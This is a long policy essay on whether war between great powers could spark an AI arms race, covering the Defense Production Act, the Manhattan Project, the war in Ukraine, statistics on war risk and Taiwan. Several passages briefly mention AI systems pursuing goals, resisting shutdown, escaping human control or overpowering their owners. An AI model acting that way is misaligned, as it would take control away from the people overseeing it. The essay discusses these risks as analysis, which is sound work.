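- **Priority.** The government can put its own orders ahead of everyone else's. For an AI company, this would mean serving the government first with the product that other customers already get.
- **Compulsion and allocation.** The president can make a company accept a contract and can decide how it distributes its goods and services. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper, but presidents have seldom used it since.
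- **Information.** The government can demand reports. The Biden administration used this power to learn about companies' training runs and safety tests, under an order that has since been rescinded.

Agencies issue millions of priority orders under the Act, according to *The Defense Production Act*, a guide for investors by the law firm Baker Donelson. The Act also lets the government help finance new factories. Congress has to keep renewing it, and in late 2025 extended it in two steps to 30 September 2026. Five members of the U.S. House of Representatives have introduced the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which would renew it again.

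The second power could affect safety most, and its limits are uncertain. Rozenshtein wrote during a peacetime dispute in which the defense secretary threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. One demand the government might make, he writes, is for Claude as it is, without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic would argue that it offers no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's sweeping language on allocation arguably favours the government.

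The government could also order Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. The legal basis for this is much more doubtful, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and by default companies may refuse priority orders for things they do not supply. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts regard training as an editorial choice. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused the FBI's request, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law. Rozenshtein adds that the government may not need to win in court if the threat alone makes a company give way.

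Courts have resisted a president even during a war. In 1952 President Truman ordered his government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that might have hurt the army in Korea, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without Congress. But Congress can grant that authority, as it did in 1916 when it passed the law that Woodrow Wilson used to take over the railways the next year. jhallard (2026), in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, therefore assumes that a government with enough at stake will change whatever rules stand in its way. That assumption seems a better guide than the 1952 ruling to a war between great powers, which would be far more serious than the Korean War. The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles to begin with.

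jhallard, who worked at one of the leading AI companies, has more doubts about what would happen afterwards. Such companies are "fickle and temperamental beasts", nothing like steel foundries. A government can seize a model's files and computers, but it can't easily make researchers do original work for a project they dislike. They might leave, or cooperate half-heartedly. Many might also join willingly if their country were under attack, as physicists did in the 1940s.

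### One state project or several companies

A government could go further and run the development of advanced AI itself. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a Manhattan-style programme, a step in this direction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicted that the US government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Supporters of the idea disagree about how much the state would own. It could hire the leading companies as contractors, merge their research under officials or take them over outright.

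One argument for a single state project is that it would be more careful than companies racing each other, because it would have no domestic rivals and no investors pressing for a quick release. It could also guard its models better and use its whole lead over foreign competitors for testing. If the government later decided to stop, it would have to persuade only its own staff.

One argument against an openly national AI project is that a rival state would see it as preparation for dominance and might start its own, as in the security dilemma. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, merging five teams into two roughly halves the chance of disaster when every team knows all teams' capabilities. But if the mergers also raise enmity from 0.5 to 1, almost all of that benefit disappears.

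A state project would also remove some existing checks. Employees who think their company is reckless can resign, join a competitor or talk to journalists. In a secret programme they might have no competitor to join, and talking to journalists could be a crime. In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought found the effect of a single project on racing unclear. They leaned against one, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

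A government that took over AI development in wartime would do so because it feared losing the war, so it probably would not be more careful than the companies it replaced. It might well be more careful if it took over because it feared losing control of AI.

### The atomic bomb as a test

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, is the best-known case of a scientific race that began in wartime. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Germany in 1933, feared after the discovery of fission that German physicists would build a bomb first. In the summer of 1939 he helped write a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. It reached Roosevelt in October, after war had begun in Europe. The president set up a committee, whose first grant was $6,000.

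The work stayed small for two years. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort in October 1941, after a British report concluded that a bomb was feasible, and the army took over in 1942. By 1944 more than 100,000 people worked on the project, which cost about $2 billion in all. Most of the money went to huge plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

The early steps of this history fit the premise well. Fear of an enemy came first, and then money, secrecy and state control. But Roosevelt approved the expansion two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States entered the war. A war between other countries was enough to start the race, though British evidence that a bomb would work probably mattered as much.

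The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that there was no German atomic bomb. The German army had given up on a large bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies did not know this. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, once he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its bomb on 16 July and dropped two on Japan in August.

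The project had lost its original rival, but there were still reasons to continue. The war against Japan was still going on, the government had spent a vast amount, and some officials were already thinking of the Soviet Union. In July 1945 Szilard, who had done much to start the work, organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly announced surrender terms. About 70 scientists signed it, but it did not reach Truman before the bombing.

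The scientists did take one danger seriously, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans and kill all complex life. *Safety Not Guaranteed* recounts that Edward Teller recognised this possibility at secret meetings in Berkeley in the summer of 1942. His calculations were flawed, and Hans Bethe soon found that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to spread, but some worry remained until the first nuclear test.

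In the middle of a war, the scientists considered whether their weapon might end the world, and they did the calculation before the test. But the people who checked the calculation were also building the bomb, and nobody outside the project could question the result. In a fuller report that appeared only in 1946, a year after the test, Teller and two colleagues judged a runaway reaction very unlikely but still recommended more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

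Later events suggest that such caution was wise. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in the bomb's fuel, and the fallout harmed islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The wartime project was less careful about ordinary dangers than about the extraordinary one. It did not warn people living near the New Mexico test site before the 1945 explosion, and fallout landed on their land.

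### Where the comparison with AI fails

No industry sold atomic energy before 1939, so the state had to create nearly everything it needed to build the bomb. AI companies already have customers, large research staffs and private investors who pay for enormous computers. A wartime government would find the race already under way and would mostly change its direction and rules. Government funding might therefore matter less than it did in the 1940s, and government control over developers might matter more.

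The builders of the first atomic bomb had a lead of about four years, since the Soviet Union did not test one until 1949. They had time to be careful but did not know it. Leads in AI now appear to be a matter of months, and in a war each side would have better reason than the bomb's builders did to think that the other was close behind. Despite military guards and censored mail, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, and an AI model is much easier to copy than a uranium plant.

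The largest difference is in how the safety question can be answered. Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air was a single physics problem, and a few people could work out most of the answer with equations they trusted. There is no comparable calculation for whether an AI system more capable than its makers will stay under their control. The dangers may also change with each new model, so a good answer for one may not apply to the next. Unlike a bomb, an AI system might also pursue goals and resist being shut down. A careful wartime bomb project could settle the ignition question in a few months without slowing down much, but a careful AI project might need a long pause, which a government would be least willing to allow during a war.

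### Smaller wars and the war in Ukraine

A war between great powers may not be necessary to start an AI arms race. Most research on AI and war concerns such wars, and Kempkey and colleagues ask whether smaller wars deserve so much less attention. Smaller wars here include civil wars, wars between lesser powers, wars between a great power and a weaker state, and proxy wars, in which outside powers support opposite sides. The war in Ukraine is a smaller war by this definition, even though Russia is a great power.

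Their null hypothesis, the default claim they set out to test, is that smaller wars are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than great-power wars in an age of increasingly capable AI. The alternative is that the two are within a factor of ten of each other. They break the question into three hypotheses about smaller wars:

1. They make a great-power war more likely.
2. They increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism.
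3. They increase the expected harm from a loss of control over advanced AI.

They build a causal model for each hypothesis. For the first two, they also break the probability of the outcome into factors that are multiplied together. For example, the chance that a smaller war grows into a great-power war depends on how often smaller wars happen, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that leads to a direct confrontation, and how often nobody defuses it. They then use published research and historical cases to judge whether more capable AI would increase each factor, and report their judgments on British intelligence analysts' verbal probability scale.

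They conclude that the evidence gives poor support to the null hypothesis on war and terrorism, and that the third hypothesis needs more work. They judge only the direction of each change, not its size, and they don't estimate the risk from great-power wars. A claim that one risk is within a factor of ten of another is about size, so they have given reasons to investigate it but have not come close to confirming it. They acknowledge that they have not demonstrated that the two risks are comparable.

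They reach a stronger conclusion about arms races, considering it close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. Their main evidence is the war in Ukraine, which both sides have used to develop AI-assisted targeting and more autonomous drones, and which has shortened development cycles from years to months. Russia's Lancet drones use Nvidia computing modules to recognise targets in the last part of the flight. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Neither side had yet used fully autonomous swarms.

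The lessons have also spread beyond the battlefield. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Russia uses Iran's Shahed drones in Ukraine, and what their makers learn there is used in weapons for armed groups in the Middle East. Armed forces elsewhere saw how much drones mattered and moved money into autonomous weapons and defences against them.

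They consider it an open question whether this competition makes a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones and constant surveillance have made massed tank attacks ruinously expensive, and weapons that favour the defender tend to make war less likely. Much of the spending might be modernisation that would have happened anyway. They also cite Paul Scharre's point that military spending on AI has not grown at the abnormal rate typical of real arms races.

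The conflicts of 2026 provide only limited evidence that a major war could start an AI arms race. The clearest documented effect of the Iran war on American industry is a shortage of interceptors. In May the Pentagon made new AI agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but the war may not be the reason. The Pentagon had already signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies in 2025.

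The war in Ukraine is good evidence that war makes armies adopt AI quickly for drones, targeting and command systems, but only weak evidence that it makes laboratories race towards AGI. Russia has been fighting since 2022 and has learned a great deal about drones, yet it is not among the leaders in general AI. It may well have lost researchers, money and access to chips because of the war.

Kempkey and colleagues call the path from smaller wars to a loss of control the most speculative of the three. There is little direct evidence of how fighting affects the risk of losing control, so they do not break that risk into factors, which would give a false impression of precision. They describe three ways it might happen. Time pressure could lead a government to deploy a badly aligned system. A state worn down by a long war might give AI systems work that its officials used to do, along with access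 to secrets and the power to give orders. In a war zone, outsiders might be unable to see that a system was misbehaving, work out whose it was, or reach it safely to switch it off.

Each of these has an obvious reply. Safety might reduce performance very little, fighting might make commanders more cautious, and good AI systems might make a weak administration more honest and efficient. Kempkey and colleagues accept that all three are possible, and they are not sure that smaller wars add to the pressure ordinary competition will create. This path also assumes that smaller states and armed groups will have AI systems capable enough to escape human control, and nobody knows whether or when they will. The first hypothesis matters more for the second premise, because a smaller war that grew into a great-power war would also lead to all the other steps.

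### How a war could slow AI down

A major war might not start an AI arms race if it destroyed the things that AI development needs. Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's chips for training AI. Much of the specialised memory that these chips need comes from South Korea. A blockade could stop deliveries without damaging any factories, and new plants elsewhere would take years to replace the lost production.

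*Safety Not Guaranteed* describes how the United States began subsidising domestic chip factories in 2022 and tightened its limits on chip exports to China, while the Chinese state invested heavily in its own producers. Trade can break down before any fighting starts. According to RealClearDefense's opinion piece *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), China banned exports of many critical minerals in 2025 and tried to cut off American weapons makers' supply of rare earths. China had restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands.

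Data centres need huge amounts of electricity, so cyberattacks or strikes on power grids could also shut them down in both countries. An economic collapse would frighten off the investors who pay for most AI research. After a nuclear war, survivors would have more urgent problems than developing AI. A war could delay advanced AI by ten years or more.

A war that cut off the supply of new chips could slow AI development, but that would not necessarily make AI safer. The chips already in data centres would keep working, and a government could seize them for a single project. The United States depends more on TSMC for its lead, and China has had longer to get used to doing without the best chips, so a blockade of Taiwan might shrink the American lead just as enmity reached its peak. *Racing to the Precipice* treats a small lead and strong enmity as the worst combination. Safety research also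 needs computers, and officials who were short of them would probably give it a low priority.

The danger also depends on whether enmity outlasts the interruption to AI progress. If a war stopped progress for ten years and peace then returned, developers might have had ten more years to think about alignment, and the war would have done little to make the eventual launch more dangerous. If the countries were still enemies when progress resumed, the race would start again between countries that had recently been killing each other's citizens.

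Which of these is more likely depends on how the survivors would behave. They might be horrified by what technology had done and insist on strict control of anything similar, or even build a world government strong enough to enforce it. That seems most plausible if they blamed the war on an accident or a machine. If they blamed an enemy, they would have more reason to want the strongest weapons first. Poverty could also make people reckless. McAleese argues that people made desperate by severe climate change would be hard to persuade to delay a promising but risky technology. The same would probably be true of people in a ruined country.

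The years after 1945 give some support to both views. The victors founded the United Nations, and in 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, tested its own bomb three years later and spent the next four decades in an arms race with its former ally.

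## How stable the present world order is

The Soviet Union and the United States never went to war during their arms race, and there has been no war like the Second World War since 1945. A world order is the balance of power, alliances, treaties, trade and habits of restraint that shape how states deal with each other. People usually call an order stable if borders and alliances seldom change. The argument about AI safety requires less stability than that, because an order can be violent and unjust in many places and still leave developers time to be careful.

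Three features of the world order matter for AI safety. The great powers must be at peace with each other, since a major war would make rivals more hostile and give them more to lose by delaying AI development. Rival governments need working contact so that one can ask another about a secret project or troop movement before reacting. The developers of advanced AI should be in a few states that can bargain, because two governments can agree on a limit more easily than twenty.

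### Do these features hold in late 2026?

The great powers are not fighting each other, but two of them are in conflict with weaker states. Russia has been waging its full-scale invasion of Ukraine for nearly five years. The United States and Iran have settled into what Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, calls "a frozen war of rival blockades" around the Strait of Hormuz.

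The American and Chinese leaders are in frequent contact. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes their third meeting of 2026, and a fourth is expected at the G20 summit in December. They have set up a Board of Trade and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. On 19 November they held their first three-way summit with Vladimir Putin. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no date for it.

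Much of this contact depends on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029 and Xi is 73, so neither is likely to be in office for most of the next twenty years. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also expect new American limits on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to strain relations. Both governments call their aim "strategic stability", but Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, warns that they define it differently.

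Nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so two governments have authority over them. But some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and modify the model. Kempkey and colleagues expect such releases to be one way in which smaller states and armed groups could obtain highly capable AI. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore cover the building of the most capable systems, but probably not the use of systems a year or two behind them.

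### Why the great powers have stayed at peace

The great powers have not fought a direct war with each other for more than seventy years. This peace began in 1945 or, if China was already a great power when its soldiers fought Americans in Korea from 1950 to 1953, at the end of that war. Scholars disagree about whether it reflects a lasting change or luck.

Those who see a lasting change usually start with nuclear weapons. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can destroy its attacker even after losing on the battlefield, so neither side can expect to gain from a full-scale war. Others credit the spread of democracy, peacetime alliances, trade and international organisations, or a growing sense that conquest is illegitimate. Each of these could fail. Deterrence came close to failing in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went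 to war in 1914. Russia has annexed Ukrainian land despite any norm against conquest.

The statistical evidence that trade and alliances reduce war is also mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examined a study that had measured conflict by lesser military disputes between states, and found that the benefit disappeared when wars were counted instead. Wars are so rare that a real but modest effect would be hard to detect, so this finding is a reason to doubt the earlier result but doesn't show that trade makes no difference.

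The nuclear explanation has changed least, since all three great powers can still retaliate. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, reports that New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and that the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. Without these limits, a war would be more dangerous. A larger Chinese arsenal might make an American attack on China less likely, so its effect on the chance of war is unclear.

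### Clauset's test of the long peace

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether the peace since 1945 is unusual enough to need an explanation. He used the Correlates of War data, a standard list of wars between states. It contains 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The deadliest was the Second World War, with about 16.6 million battle deaths.

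He built on the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist and pacifist. Richardson proposed that new wars begin at random with the same chance every year, and that their sizes follow a power law, in which small wars are common but a few are enormously larger. Under these rules, long quiet periods followed by a catastrophe are normal. The data fit both rules well, although the power law holds only for wars with about 7,000 battle deaths or more.

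In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) called a war "large" if it was in the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars in his data, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 10 large wars from 1914 to 1939 and only 5 from 1940 to 2003. For comparison, he simulated many alternative histories, keeping the years in which the wars began but drawing the size of each war at random from the real sizes. These histories therefore have no built-in trend towards smaller wars.

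About 62% of the simulated histories included a stretch at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940, and about 11% included a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939. So the long peace could easily have occurred by chance in a world where the danger never changed. He estimated that it would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

The danger of war may still have changed, because with so few large wars, Clauset's test would miss anything but a dramatic change, as he acknowledges. The test also covers wars between any two states, while the argument about AI concerns wars between great powers. Clauset suggests that peace in Europe may have coincided with more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so that the world total looks steady. If so, great-power war may have become less likely than his figures imply.

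The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was also sceptical in *Only the Dead* (2019). He looked separately at how often states start conflicts and how deadly the resulting wars become. States started fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended, but he found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into very deadly ones.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

The table applies the earlier formula for a constant yearly hazard to great-power war. Its last column shows the probability, at each hazard, of the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 passing without such a war.

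| Yearly hazard | War within 10 years | War within 20 years | Chance of 81 years of peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18% | 44% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 19% |

The last column shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Peace since 1945 is about three and a half times as likely at a hazard of 0.5% as at 2%, which is a reason to favour the lower figure, but even at 2% there was a one-in-five chance of peace. The record also can't distinguish 0.5% from 0.1%. Someone who is confident that nuclear weapons have cut the hazard to 0.1% should expect only a 2% chance of war in twenty years, so the risk of war adds little to the argument for them.

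The yearly risk of war is surely not constant, since most of the danger comes in a few crises. A single crisis with a 10% chance of ending in war adds about as much risk as twenty years at 0.5%. An average is still useful for planning, but it understates the risk during a crisis.

### Published estimates

Published estimates of the chance of war differ partly because they count different kinds of war. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years. That is about 0.6% a year, or 11% over twenty years. His threshold is far too high here, because a war between the United States and China that killed 100,000 people could start an AI arms race but would not count. His fitted curve implies a yearly chance of roughly 2% for any war with at least a million battle deaths, but not all wars of that size are between great powers.

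The 80,000 Hours estimate of 33% over twenty years concerns the right kind of war, but it is based on 500 years of history, and states had no nuclear weapons for most of that time. Its reliability depends largely on whether a war between, say, Spain and France in the sixteenth century is evidence about China and the United States today.

Surveys of experts give higher figures. In early 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a survey of some 350 strategists and forecasters. About 40% expected another world war by 2035, which the survey described as a war on several fronts among great powers. The 40% is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the chance of one. If every respondent had put the chance at 45%, the share would have been zero, and at 55% it would have been 100%. Respondents to such surveys also have no record of successful predictions about world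 wars.

Given these weaknesses, a 0.5% to 2% chance of such a war each year seems reasonable, or roughly 10% to 33% over twenty years. Even the low end matters if the second premise is right that such a war would start or intensify an AI race.

### More conflicts between states

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a research project at Uppsala University in Sweden, counts armed conflicts in which at least one side is a state and at least 25 people die in battle in a year. It reported 61 such conflicts for 2024 (*UCDP* 2025) and 65 for 2025, the highest number since its records began in 1946 (*UCDP* 2026). *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) describes 65 as six more than in any earlier year, which suggests that the program has since lowered its figure for 2024.

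Most of these are civil wars, and a rise in civil wars is weak evidence about the great powers. Conflicts between states are more relevant, and their number rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record. According to PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, they include Russia's war against Ukraine, fighting between India and Pakistan, clashes between Thailand and Cambodia, and several confrontations involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. None was between two great powers. Russia's war against Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of all battle deaths in the world.

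The death toll in Ukraine is several times Clauset's threshold for a large war, and the war began after his data end. One such war does not settle the dispute, because even during the long peace a large war began about every 13 years. The rise in conflicts between states is more worrying. In his model, the size of every war is drawn from the same distribution, so if wars begin twice as often, very large ones should too. But many of the eight conflicts were too small to appear in his list, and a rise over two or three years may not last.

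### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, and American law obliges the United States to help the island defend itself, though Washington does not say whether it would fight. In May 2026 Xi told Trump that any misstep over Taiwan could push the two countries towards direct confrontation, according to *China fires verbal warning shot at US over Taiwan* (Noury, 2026).

Chinese pressure on Taiwan is constant but not clearly growing. Connell (2026) reports in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* that Taiwan counted 294 Chinese military flights around the island in November, more than in any other month of 2026. It counted 49 on 2 November, the year's highest daily total. Yet the monthly figure was 27% below that of November 2025 and 30% below that of November 2024. In the week around the Shenzhen summit the average fell to four aircraft a day, and there were none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local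 elections. Six times that month, Chinese coast guard ships also entered waters that Taiwan patrols. Beijing appears to adjust the pressure to suit its diplomacy. Flight counts are a poor guide to whether it plans an invasion, since an attacker might keep them low beforehand.

Politics in Taipei and Washington could bring a crisis over Taiwan closer. Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won 10 of the 22 top local posts in November, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks the party is now more likely to win the 2028 national elections. Trump has called Taiwan "a very good bargaining chip". Lissner and Rapp-Hooper, in *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan*, fear that Beijing will conclude that American support is fading and put more pressure on the island. They think Beijing would be misjudging the situation,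 because American interests in Taiwan are growing and Washington would have to respond.

Some of the apparent American retreat may have ordinary causes. Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* reports that a $14 billion arms package has stalled, but that limited factory capacity may explain such delays better than politics does. Trump reportedly told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence, which is a long-standing American formula. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that Beijing would prefer the stronger word "opposes", and that the account of the conversation came from the Chinese side.

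### Smaller wars that could draw in great powers

Ukraine has been the most dangerous of these, because a nuclear power is fighting a country that other nuclear powers arm. So far Russia and the countries that support Ukraine have not openly attacked each other. Kempkey and colleagues also name the South China Sea; Sudan, where Russian and American naval forces operate close to each other; and the conflict between India and Pakistan, in which great powers back opposite sides for the first time.

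They argue that the Cold War's many proxy wars carried a significant risk of war between the superpowers, which the superpowers managed, sometimes barely, to avoid. Leaders could talk to each other directly and usually had hours to decide, and each side recognised the other's nuclear red lines. Because patrons had only loose control over the forces they armed, they could also deny responsibility for what those forces did. Some of this may not hold in future wars, particularly if AI shortens the time for decisions.

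### Does "stable" flatter the present order?

The present order would not seem stable to a Ukrainian, and might not to anyone who read the declaration from Shenzhen. The three leaders mentioned neither the war in Ukraine nor the conflict with Iran, but they defended the immunity of state officials in international courts, more than three years after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Jonathan Eyal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, summed up the result as "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer."

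The objection that the present world order is unstable is right about the order as a whole. The number of armed conflicts involving states is at a record high, a nuclear treaty has lapsed, and two permanent members of the UN Security Council are in conflict with countries they attacked. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that the great powers are at peace with each other and still talking, which is all that the argument about AI safety depends on for now. But the wider disorder can undermine that peace, because successful conquests make further attempts more tempting and wars between smaller states give the great powers more occasions to clash. The present order is therefore more accurately described as "peaceful for now among the great powers" than as "stable".

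### Would a changed order be worse?

Some possible changes to the world order might be as good for AI safety as the present order, or better. If the United States and China settled their dispute over Taiwan and divided the world into spheres of influence, they could become less hostile to each other, and two governments could set limits for nearly every leading developer. The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on ‘Peace Declaration’* reports that smaller countries already fear that the three powers will decide matters without them. Such an order could reduce the danger of an AI race even if it were bad for Taiwan, Ukraine and many others. It could also fail to reduce that danger, because countries that lost American protection might want their own nuclear weapons or powerful AI.

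Russia and China want a world with several centres of power. In a joint declaration in May 2026, they criticised states that try to run global affairs alone and warned of a return to the "law of the jungle" (The News, 2026). More centres of power would probably mean more states with their own AI projects, and in most of the race models, danger grows with the number of competitors. Braumoeller argued that an international order tends to keep peace among its members but not between them and outsiders, so several rival orders could also be more warlike than one.

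A single dominant state would avoid that problem because it would have no rivals to race against. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence could bring this about by moving world politics "from anarchy to hierarchy", meaning from a world with no authority above states to one in which a single state rules. But a state could reach that position only by winning the race, with all the safety risks that involves, and it would gain nothing by winning if it lost control of the system that gave it power.

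The change from one world order to another may be more dangerous than either order. Writers since Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, have seen shifts in power as a cause of war, and Xi asked at the May summit whether China and the United States could avoid the "Thucydides Trap". Still, the last great change was peaceful among the great powers. The Soviet Union lost its allies in 1989 and broke up in 1991 without fighting the United States, and the two sides cut their nuclear arsenals sharply afterwards. Soviet leaders could accept the loss partly because they had stopped believing in the contest, while neither Washington nor Beijing shows any sign of losing belief in the contest over AI.

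## How an AI race could itself lead to war

The estimate of a 0.5% to 2% yearly chance of great-power war is based on history, so it leaves out any effect AI might have on relations between the great powers. If a race to build advanced AI made war more likely, the risk would grow as the systems improved and would be highest when developers most needed time.

According to the political scientist Karl Mueller, an AI race would lead to war only if it gave leaders a new reason to use force and deterrence failed. His paper appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection published by the research organisation RAND. Many writers have described possible reasons for leaders to use force, but fewer have asked whether leaders would act on them.

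### Why rational states fight

War is hard to explain because it is wasteful. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why two states that know a war would be destructive do not agree on a settlement instead. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, the stronger state has an 80% chance of winning it, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each side. If they fight, the stronger state can expect 80 − 10 = 70 and the weaker one 20 − 10 = 10. Any division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than a war would. This assumes that they can divide the territory and that neither enjoys taking risks.

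Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree. One is private information. Each state knows things about its strength and determination that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff. The other is a commitment problem, in which the states can find a settlement they both prefer to war but cannot trust each other to keep it. Some scholars add disputes over things nobody can divide, such as a holy site, but Powell (2006) argues that these are commitment problems too.

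AI could make private information a more serious cause of war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. One side might also have secretly broken into the other's military networks, so both could enter a war expecting to win. The state with the advantage can't easily prove it, because a secret way into an enemy's air defences stops working once the enemy learns of it.

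### Commitment problems and preventive war

Commitment problems are most dangerous when power is shifting. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong, nobody can hold it to the promise. So its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. A war started for this reason is called a preventive war.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the rising state is generous. Two states are competing for benefits worth 1 this year and 10 over all later years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner gets everything. If the declining state waits, its chance of winning a later war falls to 10%. Let *c* be the damage a war would do to the declining state.

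- If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 11 − *c*, or 5.5 − *c*.
- If it waits, its rival can offer it at most this year's benefits, worth 1. Later it can hold out only for what a war would then be worth to it, which is 0.1 × 10 − *c*, or for nothing if that is negative.

If a war would bring losses of 2, fighting now is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth 1, so the declining state attacks even though its rival has offered everything it can today. It prefers to wait only if the losses would exceed 4.5. Nuclear weapons matter so much to the dispute because they make war with a great power so destructive that a state may rationally accept decline.

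*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to superintelligence. It concludes that both of his mechanisms, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before one state develops it. A state that expected its rival to gain total superiority would be in the position of the declining state in the calculation, but would face an even larger loss of power.

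The historical evidence for this fear is mixed. Many German generals wanted war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to be too strong within a few years. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a bomb. But the United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. It also did not attack China's bomb project in the early 1960s, though American officials discussed doing so. States have been more willing to strike a weak country's weapons programme than to fight a strong country over one.

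### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence argue that whoever gets there first will dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes racing a mistake. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, it must arrive as a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence.
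2. States are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A rival will therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence and may attack before the project is finished.
4. A system that can overpower any army could also overpower its owner's. The sudden leap in the first premise leaves little time to learn how to control it, and a race leaves less.
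5. Even if the system stays under control, the few people who command it could overpower their own country's institutions, including the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.
6. Informed states would therefore rather that everyone held back.

The argument about war depends mainly on the third step. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might attack data centres or chip factories on a limited scale, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would not respond with full force. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This shows that people playing the role think of attacking, but it is poor evidence of what a government would do when real cities were at risk.

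They also consider three ways to race without provoking an attack, and reject each:

- **Rivals do not realise what is at stake.** The United States would then have no reason to race against them.
- **The project stays secret.** It would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, and a competent intelligence service would notice.
- **Rivals think they can win.** They might then hold off, but only if the race was so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

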